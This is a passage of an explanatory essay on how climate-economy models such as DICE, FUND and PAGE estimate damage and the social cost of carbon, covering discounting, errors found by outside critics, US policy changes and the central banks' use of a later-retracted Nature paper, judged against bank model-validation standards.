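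The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025, arguing that the group was a federal advisory committee, which by law must have a fair balance of views and open its meetings and records. On 30 January 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts declared that the group was not exempt from that law, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025). By then the government had released the records, and the court accepted this as a remedy for the secrecy. The judge refused to stop the department from using the report or keeping it online, according to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. The court ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the criticisms of the models were right.

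The EPA didn't test them either. It based its February 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding on its reading of the Clean Air Act, and said in a footnote to the final rule that it would not rely on the report because of concerns commenters had raised. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 science, although the repeal neither relies on the science nor evaluates it. Opponents have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. By mid-August the court had not scheduled arguments on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of mainstream climate science.

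## DICE and other integrated assessment models

To decide how much to spend on preventing warming, a government needs an estimate of the harm as well as a projection of the warming. Economists estimate the harm with cost-benefit integrated assessment models (IAMs). The most widely used is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus began building it around 1990 and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for adding climate change to the theory of economic growth. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out the equations of the latest version, DICE-2023.

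### How DICE works

DICE represents the world as one economy producing one good, and it repeats the same calculations for each five-year step.

1. Capital, labour and productivity determine world output. The modeller sets the growth of population and productivity in advance, and warming does not affect either.
2. Output causes emissions. The model starts at 0.291 tonnes of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output, so $100 trillion of output produces about 29 billion tonnes. This ratio falls by 1.5% a year at first, and climate policy can cut emissions further.
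3. Emissions cause warming. DICE uses a handful of equations adapted from a simple climate model called FAIR and adjusted to match the IPCC's central estimates.
4. Warming destroys a share of output, which the damage function sets.
5. Cutting emissions costs a share of output too. Cutting them to zero in 2020 would have cost 10.9% of output, and the cost varies with the size of the cut raised to the power 2.6, so halving emissions would have cost only 1.8%.

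People consume or invest whatever is left. The program then searches for the path of emissions cuts and investment that gives the highest total welfare over several centuries, with later welfare counting for less.

Under current policies, DICE-2023 projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100. On the path with the highest welfare, warming is 2.6°C, well above the 2°C limit in the Paris Agreement. However, Barrage and Nordhaus report that a 2°C limit passes the cost-benefit test if they lower the discount rate to 2% or use a more pessimistic damage function. The 2.6°C result therefore depends on the assumed discount rate and damage function.

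### The damage equation

The damage function in DICE has one coefficient, a, and one input, the warming T in degrees Celsius:

share of output lost = a × T²

GAMS, the company whose software runs DICE, publishes code for the 2016 version that sets the damage coefficient at 0.00236. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) give 0.003467 for DICE-2023 in the working-paper version of their study. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) lists the original value from 1992.

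| Version | Coefficient | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-1992 | 0.001478 | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| DICE-2016 | 0.00236 | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| DICE-2023 | 0.003467 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Pessimistic alternative run with DICE-2023 | 0.01 | 9% | 36% |

If the world produces $300 trillion a year when warming reaches 3°C, replacing the 2016 coefficient with the 2023 one adds $3 trillion to the estimated annual damage. The revision came from a new reading of the literature rather than from any new disaster.

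Of the 3.1%, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies of global damage and 1.0 from a study of tipping points. Barrage and Nordhaus added the remaining 0.5 by judgement, to allow for harm that the studies omit. SR 11-7 allowed such adjustments if developers documented them, as Barrage and Nordhaus did.

They calibrated the equation for warming of up to 4°C and put a "warning label" on its use at higher temperatures. But a standard run of DICE covers 500 years, and if warming reaches 3.6°C by 2100 and continues, much of the later damage comes from temperatures above 4°C. A lower discount rate gives those later centuries more weight, which makes the result depend more on the least reliable part of the equation.

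### The damage from one more tonne

In principle, a modeller estimates the social cost of carbon by running DICE twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions, and discounting the resulting differences in consumption to the present.

A rough version fits on the back of an envelope. The IPCC estimates that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by 0.45 trillionths of a degree. Suppose the world is already 2°C warmer than before industrialisation and produces $150 trillion a year. If the loss is a × T², a small amount of extra warming costs 2 × a × T of output per degree. With the 2023 coefficient, the tonne therefore costs

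2 × 0.003467 × 2 × $150 trillion × 0.45 trillionths = $0.94 a year

The warming from that tonne lasts for centuries. If the yearly damage grows with the economy at rate g, and the discount rate is r, all the future damage is worth $0.94 / (r − g) today. The table uses a growth rate of 2% and compares the results with the full model's for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Discount rate | Rough version, 2016 coefficient | Rough version, 2023 coefficient | Full DICE-2023 |
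|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21 | $31 | $32 |
| 4% | $32 | $47 | $49 |
| 3% | $64 | $94 | $87 |
| 2% | no finite value | no finite value | $176 |
| 1% | no finite value | no finite value | $485 |

The close match in the first three rows is partly luck, because the rough version ignores further warming and slowing growth. The rough version still shows why the discount rate has such a large effect. Nordhaus found in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017) that the important quantity is the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. When the discount rate falls from 4% to 3%, that gap halves and the rough estimate doubles. The newer damage coefficient raises the estimate by about half.

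Economists commonly build the discount rate from two judgements:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is how much less a person's welfare counts only because they live later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, uses this formula to explain a famous disagreement between the economist Nicholas Stern and Nordhaus. In 2007 Stern set δ at about zero on ethical grounds and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of 2% if the economy grows by 2% a year. A year later Nordhaus chose 1.5% and 2 to match market returns on investment, which gives 5.5%. Stern's conclusions implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a tonne, while Nordhaus's implied $20 or less.

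DICE-2023 uses a discount rate that starts at 4.5% and declines over time, and its main estimate of the social cost of carbon is $66 a tonne. Market data on the interest rates people accept for themselves cannot establish how much a government ought to care about people who will be born in 2150.

### Pindyck's critique

Robert Pindyck, an MIT economist, accepts that emissions do harm and that governments should make people pay for it. But in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he says that calling IAMs "close to useless" for policy analysis is generous, because their apparent precision misleads governments. Rossi relied on this critique when testifying to Congress.

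Much of the criticism of integrated assessment models concerns their conceptual soundness. Pindyck argues that modellers can get almost any result they want by choosing the discount rate, that nobody knows how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and that the damage function in DICE is "made up out of thin air". In Pindyck's view, assigning probabilities to the damage coefficient does not help, because the probabilities are guesses too.

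DICE illustrates that last problem. According to *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024), Nordhaus in 2018 gave the damage coefficient a normal distribution with a mean of 0.00236 and a standard deviation of half that. Under that distribution, the coefficient of 0.01 that Barrage and Nordhaus later tested as a reasonable, more pessimistic alternative would be practically impossible, because it is more than six standard deviations from the mean.

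The damage curve in DICE has some empirical basis, so saying it came from "thin air" is an exaggeration. In *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) fitted the curve to 36 estimates from 27 studies. The fit gives a loss of 1.63% at 3°C, plus or minus 1.77 points, so the evidence is too weak to rule out zero loss. When they let the data determine the exponent, they got about 1.3 on average instead of the 2 that DICE uses. They also found no sign of a sudden rise in damage, but most of the estimates are for 2 to 4°C, and the studies generally leave out the kinds of harm that might cause such a rise.

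Other economists have drawn very different estimates from overlapping literature. Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and Not So Far Between*, tried to correct for problems such as duplicate estimates, and the 9% loss at 3°C in the earlier table is a middle value from their results. A bank whose model gave a third of the loss in a benchmark would have had to find out why. Barrage and Nordhaus expressed reservations about Howard and Sterner's sample and procedures, but they also ran DICE with the higher figure and published the result. The change raised the social cost of carbon for 2020 to $124, compared with $50 on the model's own best path. Researchers still test rival equations in this way. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes one that gives a 2.1% loss at 3°C, well below the DICE figure.

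Pindyck's other main objection is that IAMs reveal nothing about the possibility of catastrophe, which he considers the best reason for strict climate policy. DICE has a structural problem with catastrophes because its productivity grows regardless of the climate. Growth of 2% a year makes output about seven times as large after a century, and a 12.5% loss at 6°C still leaves it more than six times as large. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) argues that the model cannot produce an economic collapse, and tests this by raising the damage coefficient as far as 0.19. Such tests are useful for the same reason that SR 11-7 asked banks to try extreme inputs.

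A larger loss at high temperatures does not always change the recommended policy much. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* used RICE, the regional version of DICE, with damage functions under which the world loses half its output at 6°C or even at 4°C. For most reasonable settings, these functions had a small effect on the best carbon price compared with assumptions about how damage falls on rich and poor. One likely reason is that the catastrophe arrives late, so discounting reduces the present value of its losses.

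### The case for writing the assumptions down

Defenders of IAMs concede much of this. Weyant acknowledges that results vary by up to a factor of ten between models, and between plausible settings of one model, but argues that the models have been especially useful for identifying which assumptions drive the results. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the damage estimates as highly uncertain but defend simple models as a way to think clearly about trade-offs between the present and the future.

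Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, argue from a court ruling that the government will put some value on lower carbon emissions whatever economists think of the models. They conclude that this value should come from a process that outsiders can replicate and experts regularly review. In 2006 American regulators set fuel-economy standards for light trucks without counting any benefit from lower carbon emissions, because they considered the value too uncertain. A federal appeals court ruled that this was arbitrary, since the value was "certainly not zero". The regulators then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of $14 and zero.

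Pindyck proposes asking experts directly how likely large losses are, in response to the argument that they already have models in their heads and might as well make them explicit. A panel might put the chance of losing 10% of world output in fifty years at 20%, of losing 30% at 10%, and of losing 50% at 5%. The expected loss would then be 2% + 3% + 2.5% = 7.5%. If preventing that loss is worth $60 trillion today and requires cutting emissions by 600 billion tonnes in total, the social cost of carbon is about $100 a tonne. This is an average over the whole cut, and the next tonne may do more or less damage.

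Pindyck published such a survey in 2019. The answers implied $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept only the more confident experts. The result depended heavily on whose answers he included, and the method still required a discount rate.

Pindyck has also argued that the choice of model hardly matters once the discount rate is settled. Figures in Nordhaus's 2017 paper contradict this. In 2013 the US government ran three IAMs with the same economic growth, emissions and discount rates, and got these estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020:

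| Discount rate | FUND | DICE | PAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 | $12 | $23 |
| 3% | $22 | $40 | $74 |
| 2.5% | $37 | $59 | $105 |

At a 3% discount rate, PAGE's estimate of the social cost of carbon is more than three times FUND's. The US government averaged the estimates from DICE, PAGE and FUND, which would be reasonable only if it had no grounds for thinking one model was better than another.

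Writing the assumptions down has one clear advantage, which is that other people can find the mistakes. Nobody can recalculate an expert's hunch.

### Mistakes that outsiders found

FUND, which Richard Tol developed and now maintains with David Anthoff, calculates damage separately for 16 regions and 14 categories, including farming, heating and storms. In 2012 Frank Ackerman and Charles Munitz reported that FUND's farming equation could divide by a number close to zero.

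The equation assumed that each region's farms do best at some particular amount of warming. In simplified form, it drew a parabola with its peak at that best temperature, starting from no effect at zero warming and passing through an estimated effect at 3.2°C. A parabola is symmetrical, so if it peaks at 1.6°C it must return to zero at 3.2°C and cannot pass through any other value there. If B is the best temperature and E the estimated effect at 3.2°C, then

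effect = E × (T² − 2BT) / (10.24 − 6.4B)

and the bottom of the fraction is zero when B is 1.6. Suppose E is a gain of 1%. If B is 1.61, warming of 2°C raises farm output by 38%. If B is 1.59, the same warming cuts it by 37%.

FUND drew B at random in thousands of simulations. The chance of drawing exactly 1.6 is zero, but draws close to 1.6 are enough to distort the average. Anthoff and Tol disputed the criticism. But in its 2013 technical update, the government's working group on the social cost of carbon acknowledged that the old form could produce unintended extreme results as the denominator approached zero, and reported that a newer version of FUND had removed the problem. The group had used the old version for its official 2010 estimate. Under SR 11-7, issued in 2011, a bank's validators were supposed to test for this kind of failure.

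The other well-known case is a survey of damage estimates that Tol published in 2009. Critics, including Bob Ward of the London School of Economics, found that it misreported some results. Tol's 2014 correction also contained errors, and the journal published an editorial statement in 2015. Nordhaus and Moffat then checked the original studies and found that 7 of the 14 estimates in the first survey, and 10 of the 21 in the corrected one, were wrong or impossible to replicate. The first survey had listed two losses, of 2.5% and 0.9% of output, as gains. Many of the other discrepancies arose because the original studies did not give a clear global figure.

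These errors spread to other models. Nordhaus has acknowledged that the 2013 version of DICE took its damage estimates from the faulty survey. Under SR 11-7, regulators asked banks to check the data they fed into their models, and checking the 14 numbers in this case would have been quick.

The corrections need checking as well. Nordhaus and Moffat's abstract gives a loss of 8.06% at 6°C, but their figures give 8.16%. An equation in Nordhaus's 2017 article, as printed, multiplies output by the share lost instead of the share that remains, which would leave the world with about 2% of its output at 3°C. Barrage and Nordhaus call the 2023 damage coefficient almost twice the 2016 one, but it is about one and a half times as large. None of these errors changes the models' results, and readers can find them with simple arithmetic. The formula that halved JPMorgan's volatility estimate was no harder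 to check, but it was in a private spreadsheet.

### What cannot be back-tested

At 1.4°C of warming, the 2016 coefficient implies that the world is losing 0.46% of its output, and the 2023 one implies 0.68%. That gap is too small to detect, and it would be large only at temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. The central banks' scenario builders use studies of unusually hot years, which add data, but Pindyck objects that these studies cover only small changes over short periods.

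People will eventually observe the damage in the distant future, but no event could show that an ethical parameter such as δ should have been 0 instead of 1.5%. A validator can check whether modellers chose the value openly and whether they show results for other values. Whoever is responsible for the policy should choose the value, much as a bank's directors, not its modellers, decide how much risk to accept.

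Validators can still check other parts of DICE against outcomes, including its assumptions about growth and emissions. In 2016 Nordhaus changed the assumed decline in emissions per dollar of output to 1.5% a year, because recent data showed a faster fall than before. Before 2023, DICE's climate equations left out the tendency of oceans and forests to absorb a smaller share of carbon dioxide as emissions mount. The 2023 equations include it and match past concentrations well, although Barrage and Nordhaus note that the equations perform poorly for extremely large emissions.

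### Testing the detailed energy models

Process-based IAMs, which calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target, contain many more figures that people can check, such as solar panel prices, car sales and coal plant output.

The best-known failure of integrated assessment models is in projecting the cost of solar power. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was about 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 under the average projection and about $54 under the most optimistic, but it actually cost about $20. All the projections missed in the same direction, so bad luck is not a believable explanation. Many modellers had limited how fast costs could fall or how much solar power a grid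 could take. These errors made climate policy look too expensive, but many of the same scenarios also made it look too cheap by relying on carbon capture, which has grown much more slowly than they assumed.

The solar error may also affect DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus took the price of replacing the last fossil fuels, $515 a tonne in 2050, from a comparison of detailed models. They note that this is high relative to some estimates for renewable energy and carbon capture. In DICE, the cost of reaching zero emissions is proportional to this price, so a price that is a third too high would make that cost a third too high.

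Hindcasts test the models' logic as well as their inputs. In 2016, Evelina Trutnevyte ran a cost-minimising model of Britain's electricity system under the conditions of 1990 to 2014 and compared its cheapest path with what happened. The real system cost 9% to 23% more, depending on the assumptions. Governments and companies do not simply choose the cheapest option, so a model that assumes they do will forecast poorly even if every price in it is right. It may still give a good estimate of the lowest cost of meeting a target. Also in 2016, Shinichiro Fujimori and colleagues ran a global model over past decades and found that it reproduced total energy use better than the use of particular fuels in particular regions.

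Researchers have proposed ways to make such tests routine. Valeria Jana Schwanitz (2013) set out a framework that covers a model's documentation, concepts and code as well as its behaviour, and asks modellers to involve the people who use the results. Charlie Wilson and colleagues (2021) reviewed six methods:

- simulations of past periods
- comparison with recent observations
- checks against "stylised facts", such as the slow spread of new technologies
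- comparison of simple and complex models
- comparison of different teams' models
- sensitivity analysis

They recommend combining the methods because each misses some errors. Comparing different teams' models, for example, would not have exposed the error about solar power, because the teams shared it. Wilson and colleagues judge a model by whether it is appropriate, interpretable, credible and relevant to the question, which closely resembles validation for an intended use. But neither framework sets a level of error at which a team has to stop using its model, or gives anyone the authority to make it stop.

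### Review with a government behind it

For a time, the people who used the social cost of carbon did listen to its reviewers. The government's working group asked the National Academies how to improve its estimates, and a committee of 13 specialists answered in January 2017, after another 13 had reviewed the draft. Its report, *Valuing Climate Damages*, recommended replacing the average of three complete IAMs with four separate modules, for the economy, the climate, damages and discounting, so that specialists could test and update each one. The committee also wanted damage estimates to include adaptation and sudden changes, and to report physical harm as well as dollars.

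The committee was competent and largely independent, but its influence depended on the working group, which President Trump disbanded that March. The government's estimates then fell to $1 to $7 a tonne, mostly because it counted only damage within the United States and raised the discount rates. The Biden administration restored the group in 2021 and adopted $51 as an interim value.

Researchers outside the government built a model that followed the Academies' recommendations. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, published in 2022, used it to estimate $185 a tonne, with a 5% to 95% range of $44 to $413. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced its own estimate on similar principles, invited public comment and had outside experts review the draft. Its final report, in late 2023, gave $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020 at a discount rate of 2%, $120 at 2.5%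 and $340 at 1.5%. The EPA averaged three sets of damage estimates, one based on Howard and Sterner's work.

At a 2% discount rate, DICE-2023 gives $176, very close to both. Barrage and Nordhaus call this agreement surprising. It makes a gross error by any one team somewhat less likely, but the three estimates are not independent. All of them use versions of the FAIR climate model, and their damage estimates draw on overlapping research. Agreement at a given discount rate also doesn't settle which rate to use.

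### The 2025 orders

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In an executive order, he criticised the social cost of carbon for logical deficiencies and a poor basis in empirical science, and told the EPA to consider dropping it from federal decisions. In May the White House budget office instructed agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it, and then to do only the minimum necessary.

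An agency that leaves carbon out of a cost-benefit analysis is in effect valuing the damage at zero, even if it describes that damage in words. A bank that leaves climate out of its loan pricing does the same. Pindyck's critique does not support a value of zero, since his own survey of experts produced a higher number than the government's models did at the time.

Later that May, Trump signed another order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", with rules that apply to models generally. When scientific information is likely to have a substantial effect on important policies, agencies must publish the data and models behind it, including source code where the law allows. They must also explain the uncertainties and be open about how likely their scenarios are. The order calls for reproducible results, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. It criticises agencies for having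 treated a very high emissions scenario as likely.

Most of these rules would fit in SR 11-7, and DICE already meets some of them, since its code is public. The EPA's 2023 estimate also had public documentation and outside peer review. The main difference from bank validation is who enforces the rules. The order has each agency's head choose a senior political appointee to oversee alleged violations, and many scientists objected that this would let officials overrule research they disliked. SR 11-7 calls for validators with no stake in the result. An appointee whose president has already called the social cost of carbon unscientific would have difficulty meeting that standard, as would one whose president had promised to raise it.

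## The central banks' climate damage function and the retracted paper behind it

In November 2024 the NGFS, the central banks' scenario group, adopted a new damage function from a paper published in *Nature* in April of that year. The change roughly tripled the group's estimate of what climate change would cost the world economy by 2050 under current policies. The authors retracted the paper in December 2025.

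The paper's data and code were public, unlike the spreadsheet behind JPMorgan's VaR model. Another researcher sent *Nature* a critique within three weeks of publication, but *Nature* took 15 months to print it.

### Growth, weather and ten years of lags

*The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), estimated how past changes in weather had affected economic growth, then applied the estimates to future warming. Many earlier studies had compared whole countries. This paper divided each country into regions, about 20 on average, which provided roughly ten times as many observations. In addition to average temperature, it examined daily temperature variability, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain.

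With temperature alone, a simplified version of their equation is

growth = non-climate terms + b₀ × ΔT(this year) + b₁ × ΔT(last year) + … + b₁₀ × ΔT(ten years ago)

where ΔT is the change in a region's temperature from one year to the next. Each b also depends on how warm the region already is, so an extra degree can do more harm in India than in Norway.

The terms for earlier years are called lags. Previous studies had generally assumed that a hot year affects growth either once or permanently. Kotz and colleagues wanted to estimate from the data how long the effect lasts, because the duration makes a large difference. Suppose one degree of warming cuts growth by half a percentage point in the year it happens, and the economy never recovers the lost output.

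| Effect on growth in later years | Lasting loss of output, ignoring compounding |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Halves each year | 1.0% |
| Stays the same for ten more years | 5.5% |

Kotz and colleagues projected that incomes around 2050 would be 19% lower than without further climate change. That loss would be $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. If emissions continued unchecked, the loss would reach 62% by 2100. With a 19% loss, an economy that would otherwise grow by 80% by 2050 would still grow by 46%.

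The 19% is also a population-weighted average of regional losses, which differs from the share of world output lost. For example, one region might produce $90 billion and lose 10%, while another with the same population produces $10 billion and loses 30%. Their average loss is 20%, but together they lose $12 billion out of $100 billion, or 12%.

### The central banks adopt it

The NGFS introduced the function in the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios, known as Phase V. Its previous damage function used average temperature alone. According to the NGFS (2024) overview of the scenarios, the estimated loss of world output in 2050 rose from 2% to 7% if the world reaches net zero by then, and from 5% to 15% under current policies.

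The real gap between the two functions was probably wider than the difference between 5% and 15%. The NGFS thought the old function was likely to understate losses, so in earlier editions it fed that function more adverse assumptions, and the 5% already included this margin. For the new function, it dropped the margin and used middle estimates.

The NGFS disclosed many of the weaknesses. It published a wide confidence interval and warned that the scenarios left out tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation. *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, by European Central Bank economists in World Commerce Review, also described a wide range of loss projections. Users therefore knew that the 15% was very uncertain, but nobody had told them that one country's faulty data could account for much of it.

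### One country's data

*Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025) identified the error in the figures for Uzbekistan. The Times of Central Asia reports that the dataset showed Uzbek output falling by nearly 90% in 2000 and rebounding by more than 90% in some regions by 2010. World Bank figures put the country's actual annual growth between −0.2% and +7.7%.

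The false crash came from joining two data sources at the year 2000. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports and had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency.

When Bearpark and colleagues left Uzbekistan out, the projected losses fell by about two thirds.

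| Year | With Uzbekistan | Without Uzbekistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 2100, emissions unabated | 62% | 23% |

An invented example shows how one small economy can matter so much in a study of the whole world. Suppose growth averages 3% in ten cool years and 2.5% in ten hot years, which are one degree warmer. The estimated effect of a degree is −0.5 percentage points. If one hot year's growth rate is mistakenly recorded as −90% instead of 2.5%, the average for the hot years drops to −6.75%, and the estimated effect becomes −9.75 points, almost twenty times too large.

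Kotz and colleagues had thousands of observations, which diluted the error, but the lags in their regression probably made it more vulnerable to the error. A crash in 2000 could coincide with a temperature change in that year or any of the previous ten, so it had eleven chances to show up as an effect of the weather.

### Regions that move together

The large number of regions was supposed to make the estimates more reliable, but it does so only if each region adds information of its own. If Ohio and Indiana boom and slump together for reasons unrelated to weather, counting them as two tests overstates the evidence.

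Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, checked this by examining the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the equation failed to explain. The residuals for regions of the same country had an average correlation of 0.65, and the figure was 0.76 in the United States and 0.79 in China. Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation between years within a region, which turned out to be close to zero, but not for correlation between regions.

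The formula for averaging related climate models gives an idea of the cost. With n = 20 and a correlation of 0.65, twenty regions contain only as much information as

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) = 1.5

independent ones, and the true margin of error is about 3.7 times as wide as it appears. This is the worst case, because it assumes that all the regions of a country have the same weather as well as the same booms and slumps.

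After correcting for the correlation, Schötz found no significant effect of average temperature, the variable that had mattered most. The losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049 in the original paper but remained indistinguishable up to 2100 in the corrected version. Schötz concluded that the study did not provide the robust evidence that climate policy needs.

An estimate too uncertain to rule out zero damage doesn't show that the damage is zero, and it may also be too uncertain to rule out a loss larger than the original estimate. The weather variables also explained little of the variation in growth to begin with. Adding all of them and their lags raised the share that the equation explained from 25.5% to 29.1%. Growth depends on wars, interest rates, commodity prices and much else, so a real climate effect would be hard to detect even with perfect data.

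### Lags that do not fade

Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, criticised the function in "The NGFS's New Climate Damage Function" in December 2024. Pielke quotes the article at length in *Too Big to Fail*. Hopper mainly objected that the function's lagged temperature effects did not shrink over time. A change in temperature hurt growth as much seven years later as in the year it happened, and those effects added up to most of the projected loss.

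Hopper thought this was so economically implausible that it needed very strong statistical support. A drought, for example, could have delayed effects if it forced farmers to sell machinery, leaving them less productive for years. But farmers would normally replace some of the machinery each year, so the effect should fade.

Schötz's analysis supports Hopper on this point. Kotz and colleagues had chosen the number of lags partly with statistical criteria that assume uncorrelated residuals. Once Schötz allowed for the correlation, the tests pointed to few lags or none, and some pointed to an equation with no climate variables. The NGFS had attributed most of the increase in its gradual ("chronic") climate losses to these persistent effects, the feature with the weakest support.

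Hopper writes that a different choice of lags could easily have produced much smaller losses, and that nobody should take those seriously either. The article also cites a study of 800 plausible damage functions, whose results ranged from large economic gains to large losses.

### The revision and the retraction

A revised analysis for "The economic commitment of climate change" appeared on 6 August 2025, the day *Nature* published the critique by Bearpark and colleagues. The revision corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates calculated across two data sources, added a control for long-term trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart.

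| Result for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Average income loss | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Likely range | 11% to 29% | 6% to 31% |
| Loss per year | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Loss compared with the cost of a 2°C limit | 6 times | 5 times |

PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) explains that the dollar loss fell by more than the percentage loss because the revision shifted damage towards poorer regions. PIK also says that removing Uzbekistan from the data now leaves the estimate within the main range of uncertainty.

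The small change in the central estimate is surprising, because leaving Uzbekistan out of the original equation had cut it to 6%. The researchers changed both the data and the equation, and PIK gives one figure for the combined effect of correcting the Uzbek data and adding the new controls. A validator would want to see the corrected data run through the original equation first, then each new control added in turn. Solomon Hsiang, one of the critics, accused them of "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want". The published numbers can't establish that, and some of the new controls are sensible responses to the faults the critics found. But the suspicion is hard to dispel when a model's equation changes after its result has been criticized.

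Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored many strong correlations, because regions that share an economy move together whatever the distance between them. The authors replied that the correlations decayed with distance. In Schötz's figures, however, regions of the same country had an average correlation of 0.65 when they were less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 when they were farther apart. The two claims may both fit the same data, because most pairs of distant regions lie in different countries, where the correlation is about zero. An average over all pairs will therefore fall with distance even if it doesn't fall within the United States or China. PIK (2025) said in a statement to Retraction Watch that the authors had also tried a 1,000-kilometre limit and grouping by country.

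*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They took responsibility for the oversight, thanked their critics and said they would submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). PIK gave no timetable. The online record of *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025) shows at least one later version of the correction.

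### Checks that could have caught the faults

SR 11-7 never applied to the NGFS, whose members are mostly the people who supervise banks. Still, its controls match the faults closely.

| Fault | Control | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Uzbek figures | Data check for implausible values | A fall of nearly 90% in one year |
| Dependence on one country | Sensitivity analysis, leaving out each country in turn | A 2050 loss of 6% instead of 19% |
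| Regions treated as independent | Test of the equation's assumptions | An average correlation of 0.65 within countries |
| Lags that do not fade | Reruns with fewer lags | How much of the loss depends on them |
| Losses about three times earlier estimates | Benchmarking | A gap to explain before using the function |

Leaving out each country in turn would have been the most useful of these, because the validator would not have needed to suspect Uzbekistan beforehand. Hopper estimated that rerunning the analysis without Uzbekistan took a small change to the code and about a day of computing. Repeating this for every country would take longer, but several computers can share the work.

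Benchmarking would have been less decisive. The NGFS did compare the new function with the old one, and it explained the gap by saying that the new function included more kinds of weather and longer-lasting effects. A hurried validator might have accepted that explanation, while a more careful one would have asked for the estimate with each addition removed, and then why one addition mattered so much.

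Before publication, a peer reviewer whom Pielke quotes wrote "I have a hard time in believing the results" and asked for more work on possible sources of bias. People still used the result, as they had used the Gaussian copula despite Darrell Duffie's warnings.

The NGFS had a clear reason to pause from 6 November 2024, when *Nature* posted a public warning on its website about the paper's reliability. Pielke dates the scenarios' release to two days later, but the NGFS's own overview is dated 5 November, so the group may have published before the warning. Either way, it could have told users at once to treat the new losses as provisional or to go back to the old function, but it issued no notice until August 2025.

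Hopper called for a "general review and update of NGFS model control procedures" and asked whether any central bank had contacted *Nature* or the authors after the warning. Banks would benefit from lower estimates of climate losses, since high estimates could lead supervisors to demand more capital, which is a reason to check Hopper's statistics. Schötz independently reached similar conclusions about the lags and the weak significance of temperature. The case for better controls doesn't depend on the right size of the damage, because a control that catches overstated losses would also catch understated ones.

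### The NGFS's answer

In its August 2025 notice to users, the NGFS said the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results", which was the authors' own assessment. The notice did not mention that the range of likely losses had widened, or that one critic considered the results statistically insignificant. Under SR 11-7, a bank's validators could not have relied on a model developer's own assessment in this way.

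On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) described both critiques and explained which results the paper had affected. It said that results reflecting only climate policy and energy prices were unaffected, except in one special run of a single model. The estimates for disasters such as storms came from the previous edition, and the short-term scenarios had never used the paper.

The practical reach was therefore narrower than some headlines implied. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists stress tests by the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan, among others, all of which used earlier editions of the scenarios. The Federal Reserve's pilot predates the paper. But Pielke reports that the study also reached work by the US Congressional Budget Office, the World Bank and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility.

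The NGFS added that its scenarios "are not forecasts" and that users remain responsible for managing their own risks. The first point is correct about emissions, since nobody knows whether governments will carry out their current policies, but it is a poor defence of a damage function. The function estimates how much a given amount of warming will reduce output, and a data error makes that estimate wrong whatever happens to emissions.

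The second point agrees with SR 11-7, which expected banks to validate their own use of outside models. But banks may have little choice about which scenarios to run. IIASA, one of the institutes that build them, quotes the statement that "Central banks obligate commercial banks to use our scenarios". A bank can question a scenario its supervisor requires, but it can't switch to another, as it could if the scenario came from a supplier.

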